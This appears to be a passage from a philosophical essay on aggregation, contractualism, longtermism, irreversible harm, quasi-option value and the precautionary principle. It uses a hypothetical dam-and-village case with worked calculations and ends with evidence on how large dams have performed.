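Curran's Late Train case shows why many people find this attractive. A bystander can stop a train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop the train however many passengers it carries. But if we add up the passengers' inconvenience, she should let the man die when the train carries enough people.

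Scanlon's test requires foresight, because nobody can compare people's complaints without predicting how each plan will affect each person. An agent following Scanlon would have to find out which people would lose and how much, whereas an aggregationist could forecast the total exactly without knowing either.

### When numbers seem to matter

Many aggregationists, known as prioritarians, give extra weight to benefits and losses for people who are badly off. Suppose the villagers are poor, and the council counts each unit they lose *k* times. Plan A's weighted total is then 200 − 100*k*, so Plan B has the higher total whenever *k* is more than 1.

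This protects the villagers from the original town, but not from a larger one. With *n* townspeople, Plan A has the higher weighted total when

0.02n − 100k > 0.01n, or n > 10,000k

If the villagers' losses count ten times as much as other people's, the total benefit to a city of just over 100,000 can still outweigh them. Any fixed weight only changes how large the city has to be. A prioritarian may accept this and say that an enormous total benefit to a city should eventually outweigh the loss of one village. That is plausible when each person benefits greatly, but less so when each gains half a week.

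Other cases are harder for Scanlon's view to handle. If we can save either one person from death or ten others from quadriplegia, comparing complaints in pairs favours the one, since death is worse than quadriplegia, but many people would save the ten. Cases where all the harms are equal are easier for contractualists, who can say that one threatened death balances another, so any extra person on one side tips the decision. This doesn't require adding the deaths together.

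Partially aggregative views try to explain both the train and quadriplegia cases. On these views, we may add up smaller harms only when each is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Quadriplegia is relevant to death, but being late is not. Half a week of extra well-being is probably not relevant to the loss of a year, so these views would protect the villagers from Plan A. If the town's bad water were killing its children, the villagers could no longer rely on this rule. That verdict seems right, but Heikkinen (2022) warns in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* that partially aggregative views run into severe problems when choices involve risk or are repeated.

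Curran describes a case that troubles contractualists generally. A volcano above a city of ten million has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing everyone. The government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each resident can complain only of a 0.05% risk of death, whereas Donald can complain of certain death, so contractualism seems to imply that the government should treat Donald, which most people would think absurd.

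Curran replies that a government should judge its disaster protection programme as a whole. A single project will probably never save anybody, but a country that protects all its cities for long enough can expect to save some lives, and those people would have had strong complaints if they had been left unprotected. This reply accounts for ordinary disaster planning, but it also makes the verdict depend on how officials group their decisions. A water minister could describe Plan A as part of a national programme that does most villages good, and the people in this village would still lose their homes.

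### Counting people and asking them

The council could count the villagers' losses and weigh them fairly without ever speaking to a villager. It might then choose Plan B for their sake, even though most of them would have preferred to leave for better land elsewhere. Asking people how a plan would affect them can improve the forecast, but it also gives them a chance to consent. Hobbes observed that what we do to someone in accordance with "his own will signified to the doer" does him no injury. If the villagers agree to move in exchange for farms downstream, the town no longer wrongs them by flooding the valley. Accurately predicting that they would agree does not have the same effect, so the town still has to make the offer and wait for an answer.

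Hobbes also gave a reason for someone other than the council to settle the dispute. He held that nobody is fit to judge his own case, and that a judge who stands to profit from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe". Even an honest council is in that position, because it answers to voters who will drink the water.

Deciding who else should take part is harder. A natural answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what is decided. If the council rejects the dam, the villagers' lives go on as before, and it might seem that they had no claim to vote. But nobody can know the result before deciding who may vote. Goodin concluded that the principle should include everyone whom any possible decision might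 affect. Applied fully, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, which is impractical. For a single valley, though, it clearly includes the villagers.

A vote might not protect the villagers, because if everyone voted for the plan that benefited them most, Plan A would win by 10,000 to 100. Giving each villager a veto would protect them, but it would also let one stubborn landowner block a water supply that people urgently needed. Rights to a hearing, to compensation and to an independent court limit what a majority can do without giving each person a veto.

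The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied similar thinking to risk in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He objected to the usual practice of approving a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. He argues that each person has a claim not to be endangered by others, which may be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to drive. The townspeople below the dam would face some risk of it bursting but would get water from it, while the villagers above it would bear their loss without any benefit.

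How a risk is spread can matter even when the number of deaths is certain. Heikkinen adapts a case from Johann Frick in which a million children will die unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first vaccine fails in 1% of children, and nobody can tell which ones. The second protects every child from the disease but kills the 10,000 who carry a particular gene, and doctors know who they are. Either way, 10,000 children die, but it seems clearly better to choose the first vaccine, which gives each child a 99% chance of survival, than to pick out 10,000 children for certain death. An agent who forecast only the number of deaths would see no difference between the vaccines.

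Heikkinen adds that we can't always put identified people first, because we would then have to sacrifice any number of unidentified people to save one. Hansson's requirement of a fair system has a related problem, since people disagree about what is fair. But both are right to ask who faces the risk as well as how large it is. Animals and future people can't vote or consent, so they depend on others to speak for them and weigh their interests fairly.

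### Burdens for the sake of the far future

Some philosophers think the greatest unfairness is how little we do for future people. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, from roughly a hundred years onwards. They claim that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

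The argument depends on how many people might live. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that giving out bednets saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. In one of their more modest scenarios, humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century, or 10¹⁴ lives in all. If only extinction could prevent that future, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match the bednets by lowering the risk by 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one chance in four quadrillion. Their scenarios in which people settle space contain vastly more lives.

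So far this is a claim about which outcomes are best. Mogensen points out in *Staking Our Future* that it doesn't follow that we ought to bring them about, because morality may allow us to give our own interests extra weight. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap by arguing that we ought to choose an option close to the best when an enormous amount of good is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral constraint rules the option out. They think these conditions hold for a person in a rich country deciding which charity to support or what career to pursue. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) conclude in a related chapter, *The moral case for long-term thinking*, that we are morally required to make such efforts.

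Greaves and MacAskill don't think that a good future justifies anything. They argue that the good consequences of the French Revolution could not justify the guillotine, because constraints against atrocities are absolute or nearly so, and because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. They also build their case on benefits to the far future that are available without net harm to the near future. This is an important safeguard, but it still allows harm to some people if others gain more. Plan A does no net harm to the people alive today, since their total well-being rises by 100, yet each villager loses a year. To protect the village, a longtermist would have to treat flooding it as a serious wrong in itself. Greaves and MacAskill allow for that but don't say when a loss like the villagers' would qualify.

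Heikkinen questions the argument from stakes because enormous stakes can consist of countless trivial claims. The argument sounds convincing when someone lies to save ten lives, since each of the ten has a much stronger claim than the person who hears the lie. He then imagines preventing every broken fingernail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. The total good might be huge, but most people would still save the person. In his more realistic example, Lisa has a million dollars for medical treatment and can either save one life now or set up a foundation that will treat a million minor ailments over several centuries. An aggregationist would tell her to set up the foundation, whereas anyone who rejects adding up claims in this way would tell her to save the life.

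Preventing extinction differs from treating minor ailments because each future person might gain a whole life, but our influence on each of them is tiny. Curran compares a treatment that will almost certainly save one dying man, Arthur, with removing a 0.005% risk of death from each of a hundred million people. The second option saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet Arthur has by far the strongest individual claim. Some contractualists would reply that we should consider the 5,000 who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. Curran accepts that this might work if the risks were independent. But with an asteroid or a supervolcano, either everyone dies or nobody does, so in no outcome would we have saved 5,000 people. She concludes that contractualists should often regard spending on the far future as impermissible when it competes with helping people now.

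Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning would also rule out duties that people do have. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make almost no difference to any other particular person, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote. Yet at least some such people have a duty to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall. Greaves and MacAskill admit that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified lives, as Curran's cases do. The examples show that tiny effects on individuals can sometimes add up to a duty, but not that the duty outweighs Arthur's claim.

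Mogensen argues in *Staking our future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle about stakes, and that the non-identity problem makes it harder to defend. Most policies that affect the far future also change which people will exist, so people who live in a worse future can't complain that a different policy would have made them better off, because under that policy they would never have existed. Greaves and MacAskill answer that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, although nearly all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any policy will change who those people are. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks future people have no claims on us. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* separates good reasons from duties. A good person might have decisive reason to help the far future even if failing to do so would not breach a duty.

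Even if present people should make sacrifices for the future, someone has to decide which of them will make those sacrifices. Greaves and MacAskill say that society today, and most people in rich countries, are far from the limit of what morality could demand. That may be true on average, but sacrifices rarely fall on the average person. A blog post on MacAskill's ideas, *What We Owe the Future* (2026), warns that talk of obligations to future generations can be used as an excuse to delay justice for communities, often poor ones, already harmed by extraction and pollution. A hostile review of MacAskill's book of the same name, The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, accuses him of wanting economic growth and technological progress "even at great cost". Neither criticism shows that longtermism is false, and a longtermist can agree that the rich should pay. The case for sacrifice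 is much stronger for a wealthy donor giving away her own money than for a government asking people in a poor valley to give up their homes.

Curran's objection also allows for strong claims by future people. She assumes, setting the non-identity problem aside, that future people can have the same complaints about their well-being as people alive now. Their claims are weak in her examples because we can improve each person's chances only slightly. If a town buries waste that is almost certain to poison a valley's wells in two hundred years, each person who will live there then has a complaint about as strong as a living villager's would be.

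## Does foresight account for harms that cannot be undone?

The strength of that complaint also depends on whether anyone can clean the wells. If the people of the valley can fit a filter and drink safely within a month, the town has caused them some trouble and expense, but if the water stays poisonous for ten thousand years, they have lost the valley. A defender of the foresight view can reply that a complete forecast already covers this difference, since it includes how long the poison lasts. This reply is better than it first looks, but judging it requires being careful about what "irreversible" means.

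### What makes a harm irreversible

Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles that relied on one or both concepts, and about three quarters gave no definition. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each merely describes a change or also evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is neutral, so saying that a cup of tea cools irreversibly does not imply harm. But someone who warns of irreversible damage to a forest is usually both describing a change and condemning it.

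Some harms are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can revive villagers killed when a dam bursts. Scientists have not yet restored an extinct species either, although some hope to.

More often people could undo the harm, but only at a cost or after a delay that makes the repair useless to those who suffered it. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible harm, only a scale of rising costs. Irreversibility also depends on the timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. If a drained reservoir took eighty years to turn back into woodland and pasture, a geologist would call the recovery quick, but a villager who was forty when the reservoir filled would never see it.

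So somebody has to choose the timescale, and the choice is partly moral. Buhr and colleagues mention two influential climate studies that distinguish a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. They also point out that people may call a change irreversible because they have decided that reversing it would cost too much. For example, a council that says it cannot afford to drain the valley may mean that it has better uses for the money.

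A non-compensable loss is a different kind, one that nothing else given to the person harmed can make up for. When a fire destroys a new car, the car is gone for good, but an identical one from the insurer leaves the owner about where he was. A woman who spends ten years in prison for a crime she did not commit can regain her freedom and good name, but no payment makes up for missing her children's childhood. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that even when something can be done about a loss, outsiders may never know whether it is enough. The council cannot look up what would make up for the loss of a grave the way it can look up the price of a roof.

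Sunstein describes such goods as incommensurable, meaning that people value each of them differently from money and from other goods. He does not mean that they are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a beach and don't give up everything else to see their friends. So even if the village is irreplaceable, the town might still be justified in flooding it. But a council that pays the villagers the market value of their houses and considers the matter closed has misunderstood what they lost.

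### Tennis, wisdom teeth and surgery

A critic can object that any act, described narrowly enough, is irreversible because time runs in one direction. Sunstein observes that if Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he will never get the afternoon back. Similarly, a couple can divorce, but they will always have been married for those years.

This is true, but it gives nobody a reason to choose one act over another, because the afternoon will be gone whatever Jones does with it. It is more useful to compare the choices that remain after each act. A council that leaves the valley dry this year can still flood it next year, but if it floods the valley, it cannot get the village back. People who worry about irreversible acts usually have this asymmetry in mind.

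Even when one choice can be undone and another cannot, the difference may not matter much. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. An irreversible change calls for special precautions only if it is serious and for the worse.

Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. A child could drown in the reservoir if it is built, but a child could also die of typhoid while the council commissions another study of the valley. American courts have faced this problem in forestry. Some were inclined to stop any project that might cause lasting environmental damage, except where stopping it would itself cause such damage. For example, an order to close a logging road could keep foresters from removing diseased trees, allowing the infection to spread through the forest.

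An irreversible act can be plainly right. A surgeon cannot undo the amputation of a gangrenous foot, but if she waits to keep her options open, the patient will probably die. Healthcare Economist's *Irreversibility and Medical Treatment* calls a treatment irreversible when giving it now changes how well later treatments will work. By that definition, even a course of tablets can be irreversible.

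The amputation is easy to justify because the patient who loses the foot is the one whose life is saved, and he has normally agreed to the operation. Surgeons also know from many earlier cases what happens to patients who refuse. Comparing the council to a surgeon makes its case look stronger than it is, because the reservoir has almost none of these justifications. The villagers lose so that the town can gain, nobody has asked the villagers, and the town will not die of thirst this year.

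### What an open option is worth

One strong reply from defenders of the foresight view is that an agent who forecasts well does not need a separate rule about irreversible harm, because expected value already accounts for it. In the formula for V, a lasting loss appears in every later year instead of only one. (Discounting weakens this point. With a δ of 0.95, losing one unit a year forever counts as a loss of 20 today, and losing it for only sixty years counts as 19, so permanence adds little to the loss.) More importantly, a good forecaster can foresee that it will know more later and assign a value to being able to use that knowledge.

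The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, showed that the usual cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a project is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. As Sunstein recounts, Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the authorities may later learn more about the forest's value, they should count losing the choice between preserving and clearing it as a cost of logging.

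The reservoir example shows how to derive the result. Suppose the council can build the dam now or wait ten years. Building now gives the town 10 units of benefit during those ten years. After that, demand for water is equally likely to be high, in which case the dam brings another 60, or low, in which case the town loses 40 on a dam it doesn't need. The council will know which by the end of the ten years. These figures leave out the villagers for now.

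| Plan | If demand is high | If demand is low | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 60 = 70 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 20 |
| Build later, whatever happens | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now is worth 20 and never building is worth nothing, so a council that considers only those two plans will build. Waiting is worth 30, because the council can then build if demand is high and avoid the loss if demand is low. Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one will learn something before making it. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Here waiting without learning is worth 10, so the quasi-option value is 30 − 10 = 20.

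Traeger explains that the council should build now only if the dam's value exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, which is the value of being able to build later even if the council learns nothing. The quasi-option value is 20 and the simple option value is 10, so the council should wait, because building now is worth only 20. Subtracting the quasi-option value alone would leave zero, which could be mistaken for a sign that it makes no difference when the council builds. Learning adds 20 to the value of waiting, but waiting beats building now by only 10, because the town gives up ten years of water.

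The result also depends on the dam being hard to remove. Suppose that if demand is low, the council can demolish the dam at a cost of *c* and so avoid the loss of 40. Building now is then worth

½ × 70 + ½ × (10 − c) = 40 − c/2

This is more than 30 whenever *c* is less than 20. If demolition is cheap, the council should build at once, use the early water, and pull the dam down if it turns out to be a mistake.

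An agent that cares only about expected value will sometimes turn down a profitable project because it can't be undone, even if the agent has no special reverence for forests or villages. It will also know how much keeping the choice open is worth. This partly resolves the tension in Ravikant's remarks, since an investor who keeps the right to put more money into the winners is planning for what he will later learn.

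But although demolishing the dam recovers the town's money, it doesn't restore the village. An act can be reversible for the people who choose it but irreversible for others. If demolition costs 15, the council in the example builds immediately, and if demand is low, it demolishes the dam and leaves the valley covered in mud.

A defender will say that the council should have counted the villagers, which would change its decision. Suppose that flooding the valley causes them a loss of 30 units, whether or not the dam later comes down. The value of building now with cheap demolition falls from 32.5 to 2.5, while waiting is worth ½ × (60 − 30) = 15, so the council waits. But it still floods the village if demand proves high. Quasi-option value gives the villagers ten more years in their homes but doesn't solve the problem of aggregation, because other people's gains can still outweigh their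 loss. If that loss is also non-compensable, the figure of 30 may help the council decide, but it doesn't mean that a payment of 30 would make up for the loss.

### When waiting gains nothing

The argument for waiting depends on the council learning something in the meantime. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. In the reservoir case, waiting without learning is worth 10, half as much as building now.

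Learning is often partial, and how good it has to be can be calculated. Suppose that after ten years the council has only a consultant's report on future demand, which is right with probability *q* whether demand will be high or low. The council builds if the report predicts high demand and does not build otherwise. For any *q* above 0.6, waiting is worth

½ × [60q − 40(1 − q)] = 50q − 20

Waiting is worth more than 20 only when *q* is above 0.8. If the report is right 70% of the time, waiting is worth 15, so the council should build now. Forecasts of a town's needs over the next century may well be no more accurate than that, in which case the standard argument for keeping options open supports building now, which cannot be undone.

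*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that waiting also has drawbacks, since it often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. If the town's wells were failing, so that early water was worth 25 instead of 10, building now would be worth 35 and waiting would still be worth 30. The post adds that an act may be more reversible than it seems, because some effects fade once people stop sustaining them.

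Other economists defend delay because later generations will be better off. Sunstein quotes Thomas Schelling, who thought it made no sense for people today to pay for the problems of richer people in the future. That is a good argument about problems that money can fix. A town that is three times as rich in fifty years can more easily build a bigger treatment plant, but it can't buy back an extinct species or a lost village.

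Keeping the option open also burdens someone, and Sunstein warns that the burden may fall on those least able to bear it. While the council waits for better figures on demand, families at the far end of the old pipes carry water upstairs in buckets, a hardship that those with a kitchen tap hardly notice.

### Confident forecasters and perfect ones

So far the council has treated high and low demand as equally likely. Let *p* be the probability it gives to high demand. Building now is then worth 10 + 60p − 40(1 − p), or 100p − 30, and waiting to learn is worth 60p. The council should build at once when

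100p − 30 > 60p, or p > 0.75

The more confident the council is that demand will be high, the less it expects to gain from finding out. For any *p* of at least 0.4, the quasi-option value is 40(1 − p). It is 20 at even odds, 10 where the council stops waiting, and 4 when the council is 90% sure.

Confidence has this effect even when it is unjustified. Suppose the evidence supports only even odds, but the council is 90% sure that demand will be high. By its own figures, building now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 54, so it builds. At even odds, building is worth only 20 and waiting is worth 30. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent more likely to do something irreversible by mistake, and it also removes the agent's reason for taking precautions.

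A council that always predicts correctly is at the other extreme. It builds at once when demand will be high, for a payoff of 70, and never builds when demand will be low, for a payoff of 0. If high and low demand are equally likely, it averages 35, which is better than the 30 from waiting. Quasi-option value is zero for this council because it has nothing left to learn, so the council is right to ignore it for its own purposes.

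The foresight view gives an odd explanation of why irreversible acts call for caution. It treats caution as a way to make up for poor foresight, so the better an agent predicts, the less caution it should need. A council with perfect foresight would have no reason to prefer an act that people can undo, unless undoing it was already part of the plan.

The villagers might still have a reason to object, because an irreversible act takes away other people's chance to contest or revise a decision, even if the council knows what will happen. They can petition the council, go to court or vote it out, but these remedies are worth much less after the valley has filled. A judge who rules for them a year too late can award them money but cannot return the village. Holmes Rolston, a founder of environmental ethics, held that we should not disturb an ecosystem in such a way that we cannot put it back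 "if we later wish", and the people who later wish to may not be the ones who decided.

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Judge Stephen Breyer considered whether courts should halt a project when an agency had not done this properly. Sunstein reports that Breyer argued the harm begins when officials decide without the analysis, because people are reluctant to tear down what they have built. A study finished when a dam is already half built will change very little, however good it is.

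A defender might answer that a perfect forecaster would know how the hearing would end, so if the villagers are going to lose, waiting ten months for the verdict wastes ten months of water. This objection has some force, but the villagers cannot tell a council with a perfect forecast from one that is merely confident, and there have been many more of the second kind. Even if they could tell, knowing what a court would decide is not the same as having its judgement, just as knowing that someone would agree is not the same as having their consent.

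Keeping a decision open can also harm the people it affects. If the council may flood the valley in any year it likes, nobody in the village will replace a roof or plant an orchard, and the bank won't lend them money. Sunstein points out more generally that people sometimes do better by giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. A law that permanently protected the valley would be worth more to the villagers than a promise to review the question every ten years. They need some control over which choices stay open.

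### Can the prospect of learning favour bolder action?

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a dam, and for benefits that increase linearly. But many decisions are about amounts, such as how high to build the dam or how much water to take from an aquifer each year. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that in such cases the prospect of learning can lead a rational agent to commit more at the start.

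*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) sets out his condition. It concerns how much one more unit of commitment now would add to the best result an agent can expect later, given what it will then believe. If this amount is a concave function of those later beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downward, better information makes the best first commitment smaller or leaves it unchanged. If the function is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward, better information makes that commitment larger or leaves it unchanged.

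An agent who expects good information expects its later beliefs to be more spread out. It may end up nearly certain that demand will be high or nearly certain that it will be low, instead of staying near the middle. This spread lowers the average value of an extra unit of commitment if the graph of that value against the agent's belief bends downward, and raises it if the graph bends upward.

Epstein's example is a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily do the machines' job, the prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines. If they can't, the firm buys more, even though the purchase is irreversible, because without enough machines it couldn't make use of extra workers if the price turned out high.

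Expecting to learn more later can make an agent less cautious now. For example, a town that will learn next year whether its aquifer is shrinking may reasonably pump a little more this year, since it can cut back if the news is bad. If the town expected never to find out, it might have to be careful every year.

Narain and colleagues argue that economists have made too much of these exceptions. Some of the conditions that other researchers thought necessary for caution are only sufficient, so caution may still be right when those conditions are not met. In the case of the firm, they think the apparent exception comes from defining flexibility too narrowly. They call the real exceptions "somewhat special", and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher, one of the colleagues, had helped to discover the effect they were defending. In a later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited (Narain,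 Hanemann and Fisher, 2005)*, they again argue that the effect holds more widely than people recognise, but accept that it fails when people are very unwilling to have more in one period and less in another.

None of this affects the choice between building and not building the dam, which is of the kind that Arrow, Fisher and Henry analysed. But it does rule out a general principle that anyone who expects to learn should commit to less today. Expecting to learn can favour committing to less or to more, depending on the decision, and an agent who has not worked out the details can't be sure which.

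### Advice for people who know they are ignorant

Calculating quasi-option value requires a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Under cluelessness, an agent has no such list, or no good grounds for the probabilities. Two writers outside economics have offered advice for this situation.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem cars caused. The commissioners could see the dust, but nobody then could have predicted cars' effects on cities with enough confidence to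 justify restricting cars.

Collingridge advised people who decide in ignorance to expect to be wrong, rather than to forecast harder. He thought they should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can detect early and correct cheaply, keep looking for evidence against a decision after making it, and avoid letting everything else come to depend on it. A town, for example, could meet part of its need for water by repairing leaks and sinking a few wells, and measure demand every year. This might cost more per litre than a large dam, but a mistake would waste only the money spent on one well.

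The political scientist James C. Scott came to similar advice in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by studying disasters such as the collectivisation of Soviet farming and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages. The planners had long-term vision, but they relied on simplified maps and models of the places they were changing. They had great confidence in those models and the power to override people who knew the soil and the seasons. Scott's rules included taking small steps, planning on surprises and favouring interventions that people can easily undo if they turn out to be mistakes.

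Both writers describe a kind of good judgement that relies little on long-range prediction. Someone who follows their advice expects that something will probably go wrong, without knowing what, and arranges things so that she can still respond. The rope that the elders told Alexander to tie before he entered the Mountains of Darkness would have been just as useful to someone with no idea what lay on the other side.

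Scott's advice to prefer small, reversible steps has limits. Some worthwhile projects, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished, and a town that repairs its pipes every year for thirty years may spend more than a dam would have cost. Some of the best things people have done, such as eradicating smallpox, were meant to be irreversible. A preference for reversible acts can also protect a bad state of affairs, because leaving things alone usually looks reversible even when people are suffering irreversible harm. Scott's rule can allow for these cases because it is a preference and not a ban, but it doesn't specify how strong the preference should be.

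### The dispute over precaution

Governments have tried to turn such caution into a principle. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2003) gives the popular form as "better safe than sorry".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that one motive for the precautionary principle is a history of serious damage after people ignored early warnings. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* says some of the opposition to precaution comes from vested interests worried about short-term costs, and some from scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. That standard of proof is reasonable for a scientist deciding what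 to publish, but much less reasonable for a council deciding whether children should drink the water this summer.

The main criticism is that a strong principle of precaution forbids everything, including the precautions. Sunstein points out that cutting fossil fuel use to limit climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Money spent on new equipment also cannot be recovered. Someone who overlooks the risks of either acting or waiting will think the principle clearly supports that choice. Similarly, the council could cite precaution to support building the dam, in case of drought, and the villagers could cite it to oppose it.

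A weaker version of the precautionary principle avoids this difficulty but may add little. The Rio Declaration only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. Anyone who calculates expected value already rejects that reason, since a 10% chance of harm counts in the calculation even without proof. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argue that every form of the principle is vague and ambiguous. Words such as "serious" certainly leave officials a lot of room for interpretation.

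As a compromise, Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The judge Richard Posner used this reasoning to support cutting greenhouse gas emissions early, because the gases stay in the air for so long. Others used it to support delay, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Sunstein favors early action because he thinks the damage from climate change is the greater loss. He may well be right, but his conclusion depends on comparing how likely and how large the losses are on each side, which requires a forecast.

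The critics are right that precaution can't replace that comparison. Precaution is most useful when the two possible mistakes are clearly unequal, because one would lose some money or a few years and the other would destroy something nobody can restore. A council that patches the pipes and turns out to be wrong can still build the dam ten years late, but it has no comparable remedy if it floods the valley by mistake, and the villagers have even fewer options than the council.

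## How do the three tests judge real long-term decisions?

In the reservoir example, the forecasts are right by assumption, but governments and companies have built more than 45,000 large dams on forecasts that could be wrong. Researchers have compared some of those forecasts with the results. Two other long-term decisions are burying nuclear waste, which requires planning for far longer than farming has existed, and eradicating smallpox, a deliberate and permanent change that hardly anyone regrets. In all three cases, the questions are how far ahead the planners looked, whose losses they counted, and what anyone could undo.

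### Large dams

Planners justify a large dam by its distant benefits, such as decades of irrigation, electricity or flood protection. In the 1970s, when construction peaked, two or three large dams went into service every day. Opposition also grew, and in 1998 it led to the World Commission on Dams, an independent body whose twelve members included an engineer who had spent his career designing dams and a woman who campaigned against one. The commission's report, *Dams and Development* (2000), compares dams' performance with the targets their promoters had set. It draws on eight detailed case studies, a survey of 125 dams and more than 900 submissions.

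The benefits were large but often smaller than planners had forecast. About 30 to 40% of the world's irrigated land relied on dams, and dams generated 19% of the world's electricity. Irrigation dams typically fell short of their physical targets and did not recover their costs. Hydropower dams came closer to their targets, and a few exceeded them. Some dams were still producing benefits after thirty or forty years, so the planners had not been wrong to look that far ahead.

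Dams also displaced between 40 and 80 million people. Such a wide range suggests that planners made little effort to count them. The Kariba Dam, on the border of Zambia and Zimbabwe, forced 57,000 people to move in the late 1950s. Many went to land that could not support them, and some died of malnutrition. Other people kept their homes but lost the fish or the floods they depended on. Minard (2010), in *Dams Cutting Off 400 Million People From Food and Income*, reported an estimate of hundreds of millions of such people, most of them already poor.

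The World Commission on Dams found that the people harmed by dams were often not the ones who got the water and electricity. Even into the 1990s, planners mostly left social and environmental effects out of their assessments. The commissioners rejected a "balance-sheet" comparison of total costs and benefits when these are shared so unequally. They wanted developers to negotiate with everyone whose rights a project put at risk, and to get the free consent of indigenous and tribal peoples before building on their land.

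Engineers can remove a dam, but the commissioners found that many dams had wiped out species and ecosystems for good. The people moved from Kariba also could not have returned to their old lives if someone had drained the lake forty years later.

The main difference between a wise decision to build a dam and a merely farsighted one is how the planners treated the people in its way. This standard doesn't rule out dams in general. Kader Asmal, who chaired the commission and had authorised a very large dam as South Africa's water minister, had seen dams that displaced nobody and dams that local activists were fighting to keep.

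### Dams that cost twice the estimate

Many planners also got the forecast itself wrong. In *Should we build more large dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) compared the estimated and actual costs of 245 large dams, finished between 1934 and 2007 in 65 countries. They used the estimates made when the decision to build was taken, and adjusted for inflation. Power Magazine reported that three in four dams went over budget and that final costs averaged 96% more than the estimates. The summary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government puts the average overrun at 90%.

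An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose planners expect a dam to cost 100 and bring benefits worth 150, for a gain of 50. If the cost turns out 96% higher, the dam loses 46. The real loss may be larger, because the researchers left out interest on debt, later environmental repairs and the value of the flooded land.

They recommend what psychologists call the outside view. A planner first finds a group of similar finished projects, then works out how far their costs differed from the estimates, and finally places the new project within that range. She needs no special knowledge of the valley or the concrete, only the willingness to admit that her own estimate will probably be wrong in the same way as other people's. Calibration measures this kind of knowledge about one's own forecasts.

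The law firm Hogan Lovells (2014) objected that most kinds of project run over budget, for reasons such as conflict or corruption that have little to do with dams. This weakens Ansar and colleagues' advice that governments prefer energy projects they can build faster and with less money up front, though it doesn't make the dam forecasts any more accurate. If the alternatives also cost twice their estimates, the dam may still be the better choice. The researchers say that applying their figures to other technologies would require a separate study of each.

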